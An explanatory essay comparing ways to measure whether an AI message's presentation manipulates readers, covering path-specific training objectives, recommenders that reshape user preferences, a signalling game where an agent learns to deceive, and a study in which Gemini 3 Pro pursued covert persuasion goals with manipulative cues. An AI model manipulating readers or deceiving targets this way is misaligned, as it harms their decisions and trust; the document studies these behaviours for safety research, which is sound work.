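# Fixed, averaged and set-based comparisons for judging how an AI message is presented

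## Content, presentation and three ways to set the comparison

The content of a message is the claims and evidence it conveys. Its presentation is everything about it that can change while the content stays the same, such as wording, order, emphasis, tone and format. A rendering is one particular presentation of a given content. The choice of rendering can matter a good deal to readers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, though the two figures are equivalent. Economists and psychologists use the term "frame" for a feature of presentation that can alter a choice or judgement.

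Language models make the distinction between content and presentation more pressing because they can easily produce a new rendering of the same facts for every reader. One way to tell whether such a message informs or manipulates is to ask what the reader would have believed if the same content had been rendered differently. If the belief would have been the same, the presentation did not affect it. An evaluator can specify the alternative rendering in at least three ways, which can give opposite verdicts on the same message. A fixed comparison uses a single default rendering. An averaged comparison uses the mean over many renderings. A set-based comparison uses a set of admissible renderings and attributes to the content only the belief change that every one of them produces.

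### Why a change of belief is not enough

Measuring only how far the reader's belief moved would be simpler than comparing renderings, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find serious problems with this approach in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. It would count any significant departure from a person's initial state as harmful, yet people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes do them good. The paper gives the examples of a news recommender that keeps a user informed and a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it left the students' beliefs unchanged.

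Experiments with chatbots also suggest that a large shift in belief can come mostly from facts. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 1,290 American adults who each believed some conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when the AI had its standard instructions to argue against the theory, and by 11.6 when it was told to inform and not to persuade. It fell by only 3.8 when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning and relied much more on stories and metaphors. However, the AI wrote each conversation afresh, so the groups differed in content as well as presentation, and the experiment is not a clean comparison of renderings. It could also reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points between the standard version and most of the others.

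Now set beside this *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics to the user during the conversation. Users who saw the disclosures moved 12 points less toward the chatbot's objective than users who did not, a cut of 78%, which puts the shift without disclosures at around 15 points. That is 11 points in one experiment and 15 in the other, and the total shift gives no hint that evidence did most of the work in the first while much of the second vanished once users knew what the chatbot was up to. (The 78% is no measure of presentation either. A reader who learns that a chatbot is working on them may well discount its facts along with its tricks.)

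### Two routes from a message to a belief

The evaluator wants to divide the shift in the reader's belief into a part due to the message's content and a part due to its presentation. A causal diagram can show this, with arrows from the message to its content and to its presentation, and from each of these to the reader's belief. The aim is to measure the effect that passes through presentation.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use diagrams of this kind for a system that recommends posts. A post affects a user's clicks directly, and it also affects them by changing the user's opinions. To separate these effects they define a nested counterfactual: how likely the user would be to click on an ordinary post if their opinions were the ones that some other post would have produced. One route carries one post and the other route carries another. For a message, the same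 trick is to let the content route carry the message the sender chose while the presentation route carries a different rendering. (Training an agent on path-specific effects, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose, relies on the same device.)

Once a reader has seen one rendering of a message, they can't respond to another as if they hadn't seen the first. Experimenters therefore assign readers to renderings at random and compare the group averages.

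The diagram also assumes that content and presentation can be separated, which is sometimes false. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) sets out an economic model in which a sender picks a framing before learning the facts, because a framing that varied with the facts would work just like a signal about them. Suppose a drug company leads with relative figures only when the absolute benefit is tiny. An alert reader can then infer the tiny benefit from the choice of lead, so part of the presentation has become content.

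Content and presentation are easily mixed in a comparison. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) asked 2,978 people whether they would take statins in a hypothetical scenario where their ten-year risk of heart disease was 6% and the drug lowered it by 30% in relative terms. Six groups each saw a different summary figure. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the drug, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups that saw absolute formats. Some of this gap may come from content rather than presentation, because a relative reduction alone conveys less information than an absolute one. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* gives the example of falls from 10% to 5% and from 2% to 1%, which are both relative reductions of 50%.

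### One drug, four renderings

An invented example can avoid that problem. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of an illness from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. An AI health assistant tells a reader about the drug, and every version of the message it might send states both rates, so only the emphasis differs. Before reading, the reader's belief that the drug is worth taking is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Leading with the frequencies ("2 people in 1,000, or 1 in 1,000 with the drug") raises it to 46, and leading with plain percentages raises it to 48. Leading with a patient's story, labelled as an illustration so that it adds no evidence, raises it to 64. Leading with "halves the risk" raises it to 70. The assistant sends this last version.

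Here b₀ is the prior belief, and b(c, p) is the belief after receiving content c in rendering p. Each design calculates the presentation effect by subtracting a comparison value from the belief the message produced.

The fixed design names a default rendering, p₀, and subtracts the belief which that rendering would have produced:

b(c, p) − b(c, p₀)

With plain percentages as the default, this is 70 − 48 = 22.

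The averaged design needs a reference distribution, meaning a probability for each possible rendering p′, and subtracts the mean belief under it:

b(c, p) − mean of b(c, p′)

If all four renderings are equally likely the mean is 57, and the effect is 13.

For the set-based design the evaluator draws up an admissible set and looks for the smallest shift, which is the least belief change, in the direction of the observed one, that the content produces under any rendering in the set. If some rendering produces no change or reverses it, the smallest shift is zero. The content gets credit for this much and the presentation for the rest:

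b(c, p) − b₀ − smallest shift

When the set includes all four renderings, the smallest shift is 6 points, from the rendering that leads with the frequencies. The message moved the reader by 30 points, so the effect is 30 − 6 = 24 points.

Suppose the evaluator calls a message manipulative when its presentation effect reaches 15. The fixed and set-based designs then condemn "halves the risk" and the averaged design clears it. Here are the figures for every message the assistant could have sent:

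| What the message leads with | Belief | Fixed | Averaged | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | 46 | −2 | −11 | 0 |
| Plain percentages | 48 | 0 | −9 | 2 |
| Patient's story | 64 | 16 | 7 | 18 |
| "Halves the risk" | 70 | 22 | 13 | 24 |

Each design's column is the belief column minus a constant, which is 48 for the fixed design, 57 for the averaged one and 46 for the set-based one. So for a single content, the designs rank the renderings identically and differ only in where they put zero. With a threshold of 15, a message fails if it takes the reader to at least 63 under the fixed design, 72 under the averaged one or 61 under the set-based one, and no message in the table reaches 72. Adjusting the threshold would fix this for one drug, but the constants change with the content. A drug that cut a risk from 400 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 might take the reader to 90 however anyone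 presented it, and all three effects would then be zero even though the reader's belief had shifted by 50 points.

In the top row, the assistant has picked the rendering that moves the reader least, perhaps because its owner sells a rival drug. The fixed design gives −2 and the averaged design −11, where the minus signs mean that the presentation held the belief down. The set-based figure is 0, the lowest possible score, which always goes to the rendering in the set that moves the reader least. A message that buries its own point therefore passes the set-based test at any threshold. The evaluator could also measure the distance from the *largest* shift, which would give the buried message 24. But this measure would give plain percentages 22, which seems unfair.

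### How the three magnitudes relate

In every row of the table, the set-based figure is the highest, taking signs into account. It can't be lower than the other two, whatever numbers are chosen, if the admissible set contains the default rendering and every rendering to which the reference distribution gives any weight, and if no rendering in the set pushes belief below the prior. The prior plus the smallest shift is then the lowest belief that any rendering in the set produces. Neither the default belief nor an average of beliefs from the set can be lower than that, so subtracting the lowest belief leaves at least as much as subtracting either of the others.

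The condition about the prior matters when a rendering lowers belief. A fifth rendering might still state both rates but lead with "999 people in 1,000 gain nothing from this drug", and leave the reader at 35, below the prior. The content would then no longer raise belief under every rendering, so the smallest shift would count as zero and the set-based effect of "halves the risk" would grow to the full 30 points. If an evaluator made the new rendering the default, the fixed effect would be 70 − 35 = 35 points, which is larger than the set-based effect.

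A weaker set-based rule, easily confused with the formula above, flags a message only if the resulting belief falls outside the range that the admissible renderings produce. In the example, that range is 46 to 70, so "halves the risk", at 70, passes. Any message whose rendering is in the set must pass, because its belief is one of those that define the range. The rule can therefore flag only renderings that the evaluator has excluded, and even those pass if the beliefs they produce fall within the range. If "halves the risk" is excluded, the range shrinks to 46–64 and the message is 6 points above it, while the set-based formula still gives 24 because the lowest belief hasn't changed. The result under the range rule thus depends almost entirely on which renderings the evaluator admits.

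### Choosing what to compare with

No published work seems to compare these three designs for messages to human readers. The closest work is on explaining neural networks. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) ask whether part of an input, such as certain words in a text, is sufficient for the network's prediction. They hold that part constant, vary the rest, and check whether the prediction stays the same. They sort earlier methods by how the rest varies. Baseline sufficiency sets the rest to one fixed value. Probabilistic sufficiency draws it from a distribution and requires the prediction to stay the same with high probability. Robust sufficiency requires the prediction to stay the same for every value in some domain.

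If content replaces the constant part and a reader replaces the network, these closely resemble the fixed, averaged and set-based designs. However, they give a yes-or-no result, whereas the formulas above give an amount. Suppose the reader will take the drug if their belief is above 50. They take it after reading "halves the risk" but not after reading plain percentages, so the content isn't sufficient for the decision when plain percentages are the default, though it is when the default is the patient's story.

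Bassan and colleagues note this dependence on one choice as a drawback of baselines, though they allow that a baseline can make sense when it has a special meaning in its setting. The statin trial shows how weak the grounds for choosing a default can be. After seeing all six formats at the end of the trial, 31% of participants preferred natural frequencies (plain counts of people) and 30% preferred the relative reduction. If the default is the more popular format, natural frequencies, which had led 52% to choose the drug, then showing people the relative reduction changes that share by 22 percentage points. If a few dozen people had voted the other way, the relative reduction would have been the default and its effect would have been zero.

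Averaging spreads the dependence over many renderings, but someone has to choose the weights. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) face this problem in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, where they estimate how one attribute of a text, such as a factual inaccuracy, affects readers apart from the language around it. They average over a distribution of the surrounding language that stays the same whether or not the attribute is present. Any distribution will do in principle, and they suggest two practical ones: the distribution in the whole collection of texts, or the distribution in only the texts that have the attribute.

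Weights from real texts have the advantage of not being invented, but they also reflect the writers' habits. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* reports that health information gives relative risks more often than absolute ones, and counts this among the ways such communication falls short of honesty. If 70% of messages about the drug lead with "halves the risk" and each other rendering accounts for 10%, the mean belief rises to 64.8 and the effect of "halves the risk" drops from 13 points to about 5. The averaged design measures how far a message departs from common practice, so when common practice is itself slanted, most of the slant doesn't show up in the result.

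The set-based design needs no weights, which is probably its main appeal. Bassan and colleagues see the robust version as most useful in safety-critical systems, where a single counterexample may matter. The drawback is that one odd rendering can determine the whole result. If the set includes a rendering that puts the drug's two rates in a footnote so dull that readers stay at 40, all 30 points count as presentation. Enlarging the set can only raise the presentation effect or leave it unchanged. But an evaluator can test only so many renderings on actual people, and the one that would have moved them least may be among those nobody tried. Sampling error aside, such a test therefore gives a lower bound on the presentation effect.

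Odd renderings are a concern for all three designs. Swapping values into part of a network's input can produce an input unlike anything in its training data, and the network's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. Similarly, readers' responses to a message no one would write are probably poor evidence of how they respond to ordinary messages. Each design also requires the evaluator to choose which renderings to use, so the evaluator, or a sender who knows the choice in advance, could game the result.

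### Influence through presentation and manipulation

All three formulas measure the influence of a message's presentation. Whether that influence counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers have not settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. It also covers hybrid accounts and the view that manipulation can't be defined. The presentation test fits best with the view that manipulation bypasses reason, assuming a rational reader would respond only to the content.

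That idea has well-known counterexamples, which also apply to the test. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new and still change their mind. They would score high on any of the formulas, yet many people would hesitate to call them manipulative. The test could also miss manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tells you about real, recent plane crashes to keep you from flying. The trick is in the choice of facts, which is part of the content. With those facts held constant, every rendering might frighten you about equally, and the presentation effect would be close to zero.

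The formulas also leave out most of what Carroll and colleagues look for. They characterize manipulation by an AI system along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. None of these appears in b(c, p). An assistant that arrived at "halves the risk" by chance gets the same 22, 13 or 24 as one that tried a thousand openings and kept the most effective.

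If every message has some presentation, an evaluator has no bare content to compare it with and has to pick a rendering, a distribution or a set. A doctor, for example, has to put the outcome somehow, and even one who gives both the survival rate and the fatality rate must give one of them first. Some defenders of nudges (small, deliberate changes in how people encounter a choice) would say that because some framing is unavoidable, the doctor's intent in choosing it shouldn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors. That response seems right about blame, but the evaluator still has to choose a comparison.

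## Path-specific objectives: training an agent against a default action

A comparison much like the fixed one can also be used to train an AI system. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this use to AI safety in 2022, calling it path-specific objectives. An agent with such an objective gets credit for what its action achieves, except for anything it achieves by changing some protected part of the world, such as a person's preferences. To calculate the credit, the designer sets the protected part to the value it would have had if the agent had taken a default action. The idea had forerunners, including a 2016 forum post by Jessica Taylor on maximizing a quantity while ignoring effects through some channel. Farquhar and colleagues gave it a general form that covers decisions over many steps and showed that several earlier proposals were special cases.

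### Delicate state and the incentive to control it

Farquhar and colleagues call the protected part the delicate state. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately changing it. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs an AI system should promote, and some would think it unethical to try. In other cases, designers could write a reward but couldn't enforce it, because the agent might tamper with the mechanism that delivers it or the law might forbid it, as with a reward for moving a market price.

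Leaving the delicate state out of the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may still change it as a means to something else. A recommender that earns a reward only for clicks can get more of them by making its users' tastes more predictable. The technical term for a reason of this kind is an instrumental control incentive. Everitt and colleagues define it with nested counterfactuals. Suppose an agent follows an optimal policy, and let one variable, X, respond as if the agent had made some other decision d, while the decision itself stays as it was. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this changes the utility it can expect:

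E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

A causal diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to the utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Attendance is on such a chain, because going online changes attendance, which changes the results. Student illness also affects the results, but the lecturer can't influence it, so there is no incentive to control it.

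*Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a 2026 preprint, calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it finds the incentives that a given diagram already contains. Farquhar and colleagues want to change those incentives, which means breaking the chain.

### Deriving the objective

A designer can break the causal chain in the calculation of the reward, even though the agent's actions will usually still affect people in the world, as a recommender's posts affect its users. The calculation uses the path-specific effect, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001. The ordinary effect of an action is the difference between its outcome and the outcome under a default action. A path-specific effect includes only the influence the action has along chosen causal paths, and keeps everything along the other paths as it would have been under the default.

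Let a be the action, ā the default action, and Z(a) the delicate state that results from a. The utility is then U(a, Z(a)), where the first a covers everything the action does by other routes. The total effect of the action is

U(a, Z(a)) − U(ā, Z(ā))

Now consider U(a, Z(ā)), the utility if the agent took action a but the delicate state turned out as it would have under the default. Adding and subtracting this term splits the total effect in two:

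[U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā))] + [U(a, Z(a)) − U(a, Z(ā))]

The first bracket is the effect that bypasses the delicate state, and the second is what the agent gains by changing that state. The path-specific objective keeps the first bracket and drops the second. Since U(ā, Z(ā)) is the same whatever the agent does, it has no bearing on which action is best, and the agent can simply maximize

U(a, Z(ā))

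When the agent makes a series of decisions, the calculation assumes some policy for the agent's future actions and sets the delicate state to its default value at every later step. It also excludes indirect effects, where an action changes another part of the world that then changes the delicate state.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward itself but clears the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person, takes the short way and gets 10. If the person's position is the delicate state, the designer calculates every reward as though the person were still on the path. The short way then gives no reward even after the push, so the path-specific agent goes the long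 way and gets 1.

The path-specific agent is meant to score lower, because the original reward left out the harm to the person. If barging carried a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent would score −1 and the path-specific agent would still score 1. A designer who could specify that penalty would have little need for the method, which is meant for states where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

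The path-specific agent still responds to where the person is. If they fall into the river for some other reason, the calculation starts from there and the agent takes the short way. In one version of the test, the agent acted at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes barged by accident and then used the open path, which gave it an average reward of 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty. This behaviour is often sensible, but it lets an agent benefit from damage it caused by mistake.

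### Three ways to fill in the default

The designer has to get a value for Z(ā) from somewhere, and Farquhar and colleagues compare three ways:

| Method | Value given to the delicate state | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | Its value now, or at the start | The state changes little by itself |
| State rule | A forecast from a rule for how it evolves | The designer knows how it tends to evolve |
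| Default policy | What it would become if the agent followed a policy the designer trusts | The designer can simulate the whole system |

They regard the default policy as the most principled of the three and the other two as heuristics. In all three cases, the value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back.

Everitt and colleagues had already proposed a remedy for recommenders that maximize clicks, which in effect uses a fixed state. The designer trains a separate model of the user's preferences, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. The model has to predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not affected their opinions, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how each post would do if the user saw it alone.

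A bad default undermines the method. Suppose the designer of the ice-cream agent made barging the default action. The calculation would then treat the person as being in the river from the next step onwards, so the agent would expect to collect 10 whether it barged or waited. It would have no reason to prefer either action. If it waited, though, the person would still be in the way.

### Side effects and stability

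Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A population of small neural networks chose articles for samples of users. A click made that type of user more loyal, and so more likely to return. By assumption, users also grew more interested in whatever the networks showed them. The training procedure periodically copied the best-scoring networks over the worst. By default, this gradually favoured predictable users with ever more predictable tastes.

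The researchers treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They recalculated the scores used to choose which networks to copy, using default preferences instead of actual ones. One variant kept preferences at their starting values, another assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and the third simulated what preferences would have become under random recommendations. Over 100 random seeds, all three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the third did marginally better. None of them meaningfully reduced the accuracy of the recommendations.

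The drift still didn't stop, and even a system that recommended articles at random caused some drift. In this simulation people come to like what they see, so an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics and shifts their tastes without having any incentive to. An earlier remedy moved the networks between groups of users. This reduced the drift at first by slowing learning, but it later made the networks more accurate, which increased the drift.

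Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive is enough for safety only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. This hypothesis is difficult to prove, because one harmful example can show that a state is unstable, however many harmless ones have been found. They also note that it might fail if the content a user finds most interesting, given their present view of the world, happens to be content that would radicalize them.

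*Counterfactual Control Incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) raised a related objection to an earlier construction by Carey and colleagues, in which a recommender maximizes the clicks it would get if users kept their original opinions. In the paper's example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and is designed to sell them equipment. It can match a newcomer with a strong opponent who carries a longsword, or with an equally strong one who carries a much flashier and more expensive sword that is no better in play. After losing to the flashy sword, the newcomer overrates it and buys one. If the system has to predict purchases from the newcomer's original opinion of the swords, it predicts that they will buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

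This works because the newcomer learns from both matches that a sword is useful. Armstrong and Gorman worry about cases where the protected variable is correlated with something the system may still pursue, such as the player's knowledge of the game. By pursuing that, the system can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the protected variable. The researchers behind the concept replied that they agreed a variable without a control incentive isn't safe from the agent's influence, and that they had added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Researchers have since defined a broader "impact incentive", which also counts influence that is only a side effect.

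Another reply to Armstrong and Gorman shows what the construction can still do. Suppose a site suggests five posts in sequence, and a user leaves after declining one. The user accepts each cat post with probability 50%. They accept a first panda post with probability only 40%, but reading it changes their opinion of pandas, and they then accept all the other panda posts. Five panda posts would bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 0.97. An agent that ignores the change of opinion values the panda posts at only 0.66 clicks and shows the cats. It does not choose panda posts in order to change people's opinions and gain clicks, though it would still change their opinions if the site had only panda posts.

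### From belief to presentation

One way to apply path-specific objectives to messages is to treat the reader's belief as the delicate state. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tried a similar approach in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, using two small games. In each game, a signaller knows a fact and a target has to act without knowing it.

In the first game, the signaller is strong nine times out of ten, and the target wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for acting according to its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). A weak signaller that retreats reveals that it is weak, is attacked, and gets 1. If it defends, it appears strong, avoids the attack and gets 2, so without any safeguard it learns to deceive. Sahbane and colleagues removed the signaller's influence on the target from the training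 calculation. This left only the payoff for acting according to its type, and the signaller learned to be honest.

In the second game, the target bets on a number that the signaller can see, and the signaller usually gains when the bet is right. One time in ten, it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. With its influence on the target removed, the signaller had nothing to gain from any signal, honest or deceptive, so it learned nothing. As Sahbane and colleagues point out, the method stops an agent from teaching people as well as from deceiving them. They got better results in this game from "shielding", which checks each candidate policy for deception and replaces a safe reference policy only when a better one passes. But shielding has to start from a policy known to be safe, and their check ran through every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games.

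By separating content from presentation, the designer can remove only the route through presentation instead of protecting the whole belief. The reward for a message with content c in rendering p then depends on b(c, p₀), the belief that the same content would have produced in the default rendering. The reward therefore excludes exactly the presentation effect in the fixed design.

Take the AI health assistant from the invented example, and suppose that its reward is the number of points by which it raises the reader's belief, with plain percentages as the default. The assistant can describe either the original drug or the far more effective one, which takes the reader from 40 to 90 in any rendering. If the designer protects the whole belief, with silence as the default action, no message earns anything:

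| Message | Ordinary reward | Whole belief protected | Presentation protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original drug, plain percentages | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Original drug, "halves the risk" | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| Far more effective drug, any rendering | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With only presentation protected, the assistant still earns more for reporting stronger evidence, and it earns nothing extra for leading with "halves the risk". This would have rescued the second of Sahbane and colleagues' games only in part. The signaller would again have had a reason to inform the target, but also its old reason to send a false number now and then, since a false number is content. So the narrower cut needs a separate check on whether the content is true. (An assistant might also shift its persuasion into the choice of true facts.)

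The default matters as much here as it did on the river path. If the default rendering were "halves the risk", every message about the original drug would get a reward of 30, and the training would count the slant's effect as an effect of the content. The designer must also choose the default style in advance, so that the assistant can't influence it. If the assistant supplied the draft from which someone prepares the plain version, for example, it would have an incentive to slant that draft. A designer who trusts no single style could use a default policy that picks among several at random, as the best variant in the recommender experiment did. The reward would then depend on the average belief over those styles, which is the comparison value in the averaged design.

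### Indifference to wording

Under the narrower objective, the reward for a given content is the same in every rendering. The assistant therefore has no incentive either to choose a manipulative rendering or to avoid one, and it gets no credit for clarity. If a reader misunderstands percentages and a small diagram would correct the misunderstanding, adding the diagram does not increase the reward, because the calculation does not distinguish a better explanation from a more persuasive one.

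A designer could always send the default rendering, but then every reader would get the same one. The alternative is to add a reward for good writing. If that reward came from readers' ratings, it could bring the problem back, since a reader who has been persuaded may well give a higher rating. The wording would then affect the reward through the reader's belief, and the designer would have to block that path too.

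Farquhar and colleagues say that one can interpret their training as producing an agent that doesn't intend to influence the delicate state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention from instrumental control incentives more sharply. Intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, whereas the incentive concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose by controlling the variable. A language model could start this training with persuasive habits learned from advertisements and campaign speeches, and an objective that doesn't depend on wording would not train it to drop them.

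For this reason, the stability assumption seems weaker for wording than for political beliefs in general. It would require that a rendering chosen without any aim to persuade is unlikely to mislead. But a model that had merely picked up health writers' preference for relative risks might lead with "halves the risk" most of the time, and readers would then end up at 70, just as they would if the rendering had been chosen to persuade them.

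### Whether beliefs can be split

Some critics doubt that path-specific objectives can prevent the manipulation of beliefs at all, because the method requires separating a delicate part from a safe part, and beliefs may be too tightly coupled for that. The recommender simulation was built with loyalty and preferences as separate variables. A real reader's belief about a drug is linked to their trust in doctors, fear of illness and opinions of the company that makes it. A designer who tried to protect the reader's trust in doctors while leaving their belief about the drug open to influence would probably find that a message about the drug changed both.

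This is a serious objection to protecting some beliefs and not others. It is weaker against protecting presentation, because the designer then has to separate the message's content from its presentation rather than separate the reader's beliefs from each other. The content may affect any number of connected beliefs, provided that the reward counts them all as they would have been after the default rendering. Separating content from presentation can also fail, as when an alert reader infers something from the choice of frame. Still, a designer can inspect and rewrite a message, which nobody can do with a belief.

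The second part of the objection is that the designer needs to predict how beliefs respond to messages to calculate the reward, and collecting the data might mean exposing people to the manipulation that the training is supposed to prevent. The narrower objective avoids this problem because its reward depends only on b(c, p₀). The designer needs data only on how readers respond to default renderings, so nobody has to read "halves the risk" for the sake of the training. But without data on the renderings that the assistant actually sends, the designer won't find out about side effects.

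### What experiments can identify

For a single message, b(c, p₀) is also easy to estimate, because an average over a random sample of readers is accurate enough to use as a reward.

A conversation is harder to handle because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, experiments can't identify path-specific effects that extend over more than one step without further assumptions. The problem arises when the action affects a variable that then influences the outcome through both a route the designer keeps and a route the designer cuts. Suppose the assistant opens with "halves the risk" and the reader replies with an excited question about side effects. The reply affects what the assistant tells them next, which is content the designer wants to keep. It also reflects a mood that affects how they take the next message, and the designer wants to exclude that effect. The calculation needs the reply the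 reader actually gave for the first route and the reply they would have given to a plainer opening for the second. No experiment can observe both replies from the same reader in the same conversation.

In a simulation, the designer can get both answers from the same reader by rerunning that reader with the same random numbers. Farquhar and colleagues see simulated environments as the natural place for their method. With real readers, the designer has to assume something about how the two answers are related, and no experiment can check that assumption directly.

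Another possibility is to reward the assistant one turn at a time. *MONA* (2025) describes training an agent on its immediate reward and an approval score. The paper uses the diagram test of Everitt and colleagues to prove that such an agent has a control incentive on the current state and rewards but not on later ones, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control them all. An assistant trained this way would gain nothing by flattering a reader in its first message to make them easier to persuade in its third. It could still gain from persuasive wording within a turn, but that effect covers a single step, and a designer could estimate it by showing the default rendering to other readers at the same point in the conversation.

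## Google DeepMind's manipulation study: static information cards as the comparison

Google DeepMind also uses a standard message, shown to a separate group of people, to test whether its models can manipulate users. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe nine experiments in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model or read a set of static information cards. The main results for the model are relative to the cards, so this is a large fixed comparison. An important departure from the formula b(c, p) − b(c, p₀) is that the cards and the conversations did not have the same content.

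### One-sided chats and one-sided cards

Each participant dealt with a topic from public policy, finance or health. The policy topics were national questions, such as whether local US police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public spaces. In finance, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective but with a higher risk of side effects.

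Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning about the topic. About a third learned from the cards. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which always had a covert goal, such as steering the participant towards the risky fund. For half of these participants, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For the other half, they specified no cues and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

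The cards favoured one side too. In policy, a participant saw six arguments for the proposal or six against it. In finance, three analysts praised one fund and three criticized the other, and the health cards did the same with reviews of the supplements. This makes the comparison fairer, because balanced cards would have mixed the effect of talking to the model with the effect of hearing only one side.

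### Odds ratios against the cards

The researchers measured four outcomes. They counted a belief as "strengthened" if the participant started at exactly 50 or already leaned towards the goal, and then moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as "flipped" if the participant started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. The other two outcomes were an in-principle commitment, which meant signing a petition or asking to talk to a financial or health adviser, and a monetary commitment, which meant giving up or staking part of a bonus payment, for instance as a donation to a campaign group. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

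For each outcome, the researchers divided the odds among people who talked to the model by the odds among people who read the cards. In finance, 99 card readers strengthened their belief and 489 did not, for odds of 0.20. Among people who talked to the model when it was instructed to use cues, 316 did and 328 did not, for odds of 0.96. The odds ratio is 4.76. The gap looks smaller in percentages, at 49% against 17%. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards, so it has the same role as zero in the fixed formula.

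These are the odds ratios with their 95% intervals:

| Domain | Model's instructions | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | In-principle commitment | Monetary commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Goal and cues | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| | Goal only | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Goal and cues | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
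| | Goal only | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Goal and cues | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| | Goal only | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

In policy and finance, both versions of the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did. The effects on behaviour were smaller, and clear only for petitions in policy and for staking the bonus in finance. In health, the model did better than the cards only at flipping beliefs, and only when it had instructions to use cues. With just a covert goal, it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

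### The cards set the zero point

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation by the model was highly effective in finance, less so in policy and least effective in health. But the odds ratios depend as much on the cards as on the model, and the cards varied a great deal. Their raw counts give these shares of participants whose belief was strengthened:

| | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
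| Cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| Model, goal only | 55% | 42% | 50% |
| Model, goal and cues | 56% | 49% | 59% |

When instructed to use cues, the model strengthened beliefs most often in health and least often in finance, the reverse of the order by odds ratio. If the finance cards had strengthened beliefs as often as the health cards did, the model's odds ratio in finance would have been 0.71 instead of 4.76, and the model would have looked less persuasive than the cards.

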